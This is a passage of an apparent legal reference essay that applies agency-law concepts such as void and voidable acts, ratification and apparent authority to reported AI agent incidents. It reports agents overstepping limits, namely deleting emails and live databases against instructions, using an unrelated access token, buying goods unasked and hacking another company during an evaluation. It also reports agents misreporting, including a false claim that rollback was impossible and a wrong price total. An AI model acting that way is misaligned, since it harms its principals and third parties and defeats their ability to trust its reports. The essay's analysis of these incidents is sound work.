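Good records made unauthorised acts easy to reverse, but did not settle who should benefit from the reversal. Exchanges had the best records, yet Knight recovered almost nothing because the rule protected the people Knight had traded with. The Australian government also knew exactly whom it had charged, but it took more than four years to promise refunds, mostly because it refused to admit that the debts were unlawful.

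Deadlines seem to have mattered more than the choice between void and voidable. Courts treated the tariffs as unauthorised from the start, but an importer could still lose its refund by missing a deadline. Trades on the exchanges are valid until someone cancels them, and their status was settled fastest because the rules set the thresholds and deadlines in advance. The shortest deadline suits a market where everyone watches prices all day, but it would be unfair to someone like Emily, who might not open her mailbox until the evening.

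Money worked best as a remedy where the invalid act was itself a payment. Even then, it reached only people named in the records. An AI agent's principal could improve on this by recording who receives each payment, message or file, and by asking recipients to report if they pass it on. That would be reasonable for a confidential document but excessive for a routine purchase such as printer paper.

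The principal should also expect reversal to take far more work than the original acts. An agent could make 10,000 unauthorised entries overnight, but at CBP's estimate of five minutes a refund, correcting them would take one person about five months. Software can reduce the work, as it did for the tariffs, but only where the entries are alike and someone has first decided which to reverse.

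## The doctrine applied to recorded AI agent incidents

The tariffs, swaps and stock trades all left complete records, which courts or exchanges reviewed. The best-known incidents involving AI agents are much less well documented, mostly in social media posts, a newspaper column and a supplier's blog. None of the four below appears to have led to a court ruling. The accounts are still detailed enough to test the legal scheme, because the people affected described what they had asked for and what the agent did.

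### A decision procedure

The following procedure is this reference's own combination of the rules described so far, and no court has adopted it. It consists of five questions about a single act:

1. Was the act outside the grant? The grant is everything the principal had told the agent, including standing rules. If the act was inside it, the act is the principal's own and the procedure ends.
2. Could this principal have authorised the act by any lawful route? If not, treat the act as void. If so, treat it as voidable, so that the principal may ratify it or set it aside.
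3. Who has relied on the act? An outsider who reasonably believed that the agent had authority can hold the principal to a voidable act.
4. What can the principal restore without destroying anyone's later work?
5. Who pays for the rest?

The second question is the Moelis test, applied to what this particular principal could authorise. A company can authorise its agent to delete the company's own files, but not a competitor's. The third question, apparent authority, does not make a void act valid for an outsider who relied on it, though the outsider may still have a claim for money.

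### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Yue told OpenClaw to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. On her real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of emails using the access she had given it. She stopped it by killing every process on the computer running it. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* describes the emails as "deleted and archived", so the agent may have only archived some of them.

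Her instruction plainly ruled this out, but the software had dropped it when condensing the conversation. Authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, so someone could argue that an agent that no longer had the instruction had no reason to think she objected.

That argument would fail for a human assistant, because losing a note that forbids deleting mail does not give the assistant the power to delete it. Yue had communicated the limit, and the software failed to retain it. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, though she thought she might have missed one. Even if she had, a specific instruction about this inbox is better evidence of her wishes than a general one about initiative.

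Yue could have approved every deletion, so the deletions were voidable. Nobody seems to have relied on them, so she can ratify some and reject others. For example, she might accept the loss of old newsletters but want everything else restored. She could move archived messages back, but Windows Central quotes no posts about whether she recovered the deleted ones.

She would probably have to bear any remaining loss herself. OpenClaw is open-source software that she ran on her own machine, so there may be no supplier who promised her anything, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". The agent produced an apology and stored a rule requiring explicit approval before it acts. The rule may survive the next time the software condenses a conversation, but it does not restore the missing mail.

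### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming service. He declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored the freeze and deleted the live database after some database queries came back empty. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent needed no special access to delete it, because Replit then used one database for both testing and live data.

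The freeze matters to the first question because it narrowed the permissions the agent already had. A few days earlier, the agent was allowed to change the app and probably its data, so the same commands might have been careless but within scope. A reviewer would therefore need to know when Lemkin gave each instruction and when the agent ran each command.

Lemkin could lawfully have ordered the deletion, which makes it voidable, and no outsider is known to have relied on it. The fourth question was the difficult one, because the agent falsely told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had "destroyed all database versions". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin did get his data back, but he had nearly given up on it because he believed the agent.

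The agent's false statement could also have kept a ratification from binding Lemkin. If he had agreed to start again with an empty database because he thought nothing could be saved, he would have lacked the most important fact, that data could be recovered. Ratification requires full knowledge, so he could still have rejected the deletion when he learned the truth.

Replit's rollback sets an act aside by returning the whole project to a checkpoint, which discards every later change, including the user's own edits. It works much better for a user who notices the problem at once than for one who has kept working for a week.

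Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of working time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised him a refund for the trouble, as NDTV reported. A refund normally returns what the customer paid, which may be far less than the value of 100 hours of a founder's time. Replit also began giving each app separate development and live databases, so that an agent working on the app would not have access to the live data by default.

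### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it took from an unrelated file. The volume contained the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation.

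Nobody had asked the agent to delete the cloud volume. Its rules forbade destructive Git commands, such as overwriting the code's history, unless the user explicitly requested them. No sensible employee would take that ban as permission to delete the customers' data, even though a very literal reader could say that no rule covered the deletion because it was not a Git command.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Even if that was true, the belief was unreasonable because the agent had not checked which environment used the volume.

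The token gave the agent more access but no more authority. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Apart from a system for third-party apps, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict which projects a token can reach, so they would not have given Crane a token that could change domains but not delete data.

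PocketOS could lawfully have deleted its own database, even if that would have broken its contracts with customers, so the agent's deletion was voidable. Railway relied on the command in one sense, since it carried it out after receiving a valid token. A host could hardly operate if it had to investigate the motive behind every valid command. But Railway's position is weaker than an ordinary outsider's, because it had designed the token that made the command look proper.

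The rental firms suffered most, but they do not fit the third question. They had relied on the records, not on the deletion, and on Saturday morning they could not identify the customers who arrived to collect cars. A rule that protects people who trusted an unauthorised act does not help people who were only harmed by it.

At first PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. On Monday he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters, and the command had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Someone presumably then had to merge the recovered records with the weekend's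 new bookings, since simply restoring the old database would have erased those bookings.

The cost of a weekend's disruption remains. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any compensation for the rental firms. Crane, who consulted a lawyer, blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work and Railway for its tokens and its lack of a confirmation step. But his own company had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. A court would divide the loss using the contracts between these companies and ordinary negligence law, and calling the deletion voidable would not help.

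### A dozen eggs

In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". As he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), he had logged it in to his grocery delivery services without thinking about the payment cards saved there. While he was away from his computer, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs on the delivery service Instacart for $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the other $18.24 went on delivery, fees and a tip.

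Fowler had come close to authorising a purchase like this. Operator had first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, and he said it could add more eggs to check the final price. That allowed it to fill a basket and read the total, but not to pay. OpenAI agreed that Operator should have asked him before buying anything.

Fowler could have authorised the purchase, so it was voidable, but Instacart had relied on it. The order came from his own account and card, and someone had gone to a shop and driven to his house. Nothing suggested that a program had placed the order against his wishes. Under the third question, Instacart can keep the money.

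Instacart might also argue that Fowler ratified the purchase if he kept the eggs. Operator wrongly reported the total as $19.68, so approval based on its report would not have counted as ratification. But Fowler worked out the true price himself, so he would have a poor case for a refund if he then ate the eggs.

Little of this purchase can be reversed. A refund would compensate Fowler but would not undo the delivery. His remaining loss is the difference between $31.43 and what the eggs were worth to him. OpenAI, which said that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, is the obvious party to pay it. Fowler does not report receiving anything from either company.

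The commercial rules for such purchases are unsettled. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that liability is "wide open right now" and that companies are negotiating it deal by deal. Luitel (2026) complains in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that Google's tracking doesn't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve. In practice, shoppers may turn to the retailer. Another interviewee told Fortune that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund. A refund works for a blazer, which the shop can resell, but it makes the shop pay for a mistake by someone else's software.

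OpenAI now says ChatGPT will ask permission before making a purchase, according to AARP. OpenAI already had that policy for Operator when the agent bought Fowler's eggs without asking him.

### Where the label changed the remedy

| Incident | Why the act was outside the grant | Label | Who relied on it | What came back | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | She asked only for suggestions | Voidable | Nobody known | Not reported; archived mail is easy to move back | Any lost emails, probably at her own cost |
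| Replit database | Lemkin had declared a freeze | Voidable | Nobody known | The data | About 100 hours of work; Replit promised a refund |
| PocketOS database | Nobody asked for a deletion | Voidable | Railway, which carried out the command | The data, after about three days | Disruption to the rental firms |
| Fowler's eggs | He asked only for a search | Voidable | Instacart and its shopper | Nothing reported | $31.43, less the value of the eggs |

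All four acts receive the same label because each act's principal could have authorised it. The second question therefore does not distinguish a trivial incident from one that stopped perhaps dozens of people from collecting their hire cars that Saturday.

Treating the three deletions as void would have made no practical difference. In a roughly comparable case, another Railway customer reported on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

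That customer had full authority over the data and had made a mistake, whereas PocketOS got everything back after its agent acted without authority. Neither Railway's reply nor Abdelwahab's later account gives the agent's lack of authority as a reason for the recovery. Publicity is at least as likely an explanation, since Crane's complaint had spread widely within a day. Railway has also changed the command for everyone. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that any volume deleted this way stays recoverable for 48 hours, whether the command came from "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

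In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the other customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. A command had wiped the tables of a working business database. A reply on Railway's forum explained that PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole storage volume, for which Railway had a snapshot, whereas this command had run inside a database that was otherwise working normally. The customer's chance of recovery depended on which layer of the system the command had affected, and nobody in the discussion asked who had authorised it.

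The label did affect how much Fowler owed for the eggs. If the purchase had been void, he would have owed nothing under the contract, although he would have had to return the eggs or pay what they were worth. If their shelf price of $13.19 was a fair measure of their worth, Instacart would have borne $18.24 of the cost instead of him. That amount would have been smaller if a court had also counted the delivery as a benefit to him, which it might have done because he had asked about eggs available for delivery.

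The label affected who had to pay for the one act that was a contract, but it did not restore any data. It also kept ratification available in all four incidents, though ratification was useful only where the principal might have liked part of the result. Yue might want to keep some of her agent's tidying, but Crane had no reason to approve the loss of his customers' bookings.

### Whether a company could disown its agent's acts

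In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). This is an example of a void act because OpenAI had no power to authorise hacking another company.

If an agent's unauthorized act is void and never had legal effect as the company's act, the company might try to excuse itself by saying that the software was responsible. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects to the word "rogue" because it invites this excuse. The word makes a program sound like an employee acting alone, although someone chose the model, connected it to tools and issued its credentials.

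Declaring an act void removes only its legal effects, not the harm it did or the liability for that harm. Pullman, for example, still had to pay for the sleeping cars. A break-in has no legal effect for a court to remove, so the victim loses nothing if it is called void. Calling it void also prevents the company from ratifying the intrusion afterwards to keep what its agent obtained.

A lawsuit filed in California on September 29, 2026 takes this approach. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness, and it asks for an order against further unauthorised access. These claims do not depend on whether the intrusion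 was a valid act of the company. California's AB 316 also bars OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires knowledge or intent, and Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) found no criminal cases under the Act involving hacking by an autonomous agent. The firm expects intent to be difficult to prove if neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated what the agent did. A company could therefore escape conviction because it lacked the necessary state of mind, whether the agent's act was void or merely voidable. Alston & Bird adds that ignoring warnings, disabling safety controls or granting excessive permissions could change the result.

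The objection is stronger for contracts. Suppose a court has frozen a company's assets and the company's agent sells a van to a buyer who doesn't know about the order. The company could not have authorised the sale, so the sale is void even though the buyer reasonably believed it was authorised. If van prices have since risen, the company gets back a more valuable van and returns only the original price, so the buyer loses a bargain through no fault of their own.

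The fairest solution is to let the sale fail but make the company pay the buyer's full loss, including the lost bargain. The company would then bear the liability that fell on the land agent in Collen v Wright, because it put its AI agent in a position to claim authority the agent did not have.

Evidence is a further problem because the company usually holds the only record of what it told its agent. It could produce the strict instruction and leave out the looser one that followed. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies have blamed a system for escaping human control, audit trails have later shown that the system did what it was told. Brinsa, who reports the remark, notes that it is not law and that the PocketOS incident complicates it. In that incident, Crane's agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access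 its token allowed.

Crane published the agent's rules and its explanation within about a day, which let outsiders check his claim that the deletion was unauthorised. A company that wants to disown an agent's act should have to disclose at least as much. If it cannot produce the instructions its agent was following, a court could reasonably presume that they permitted the act.
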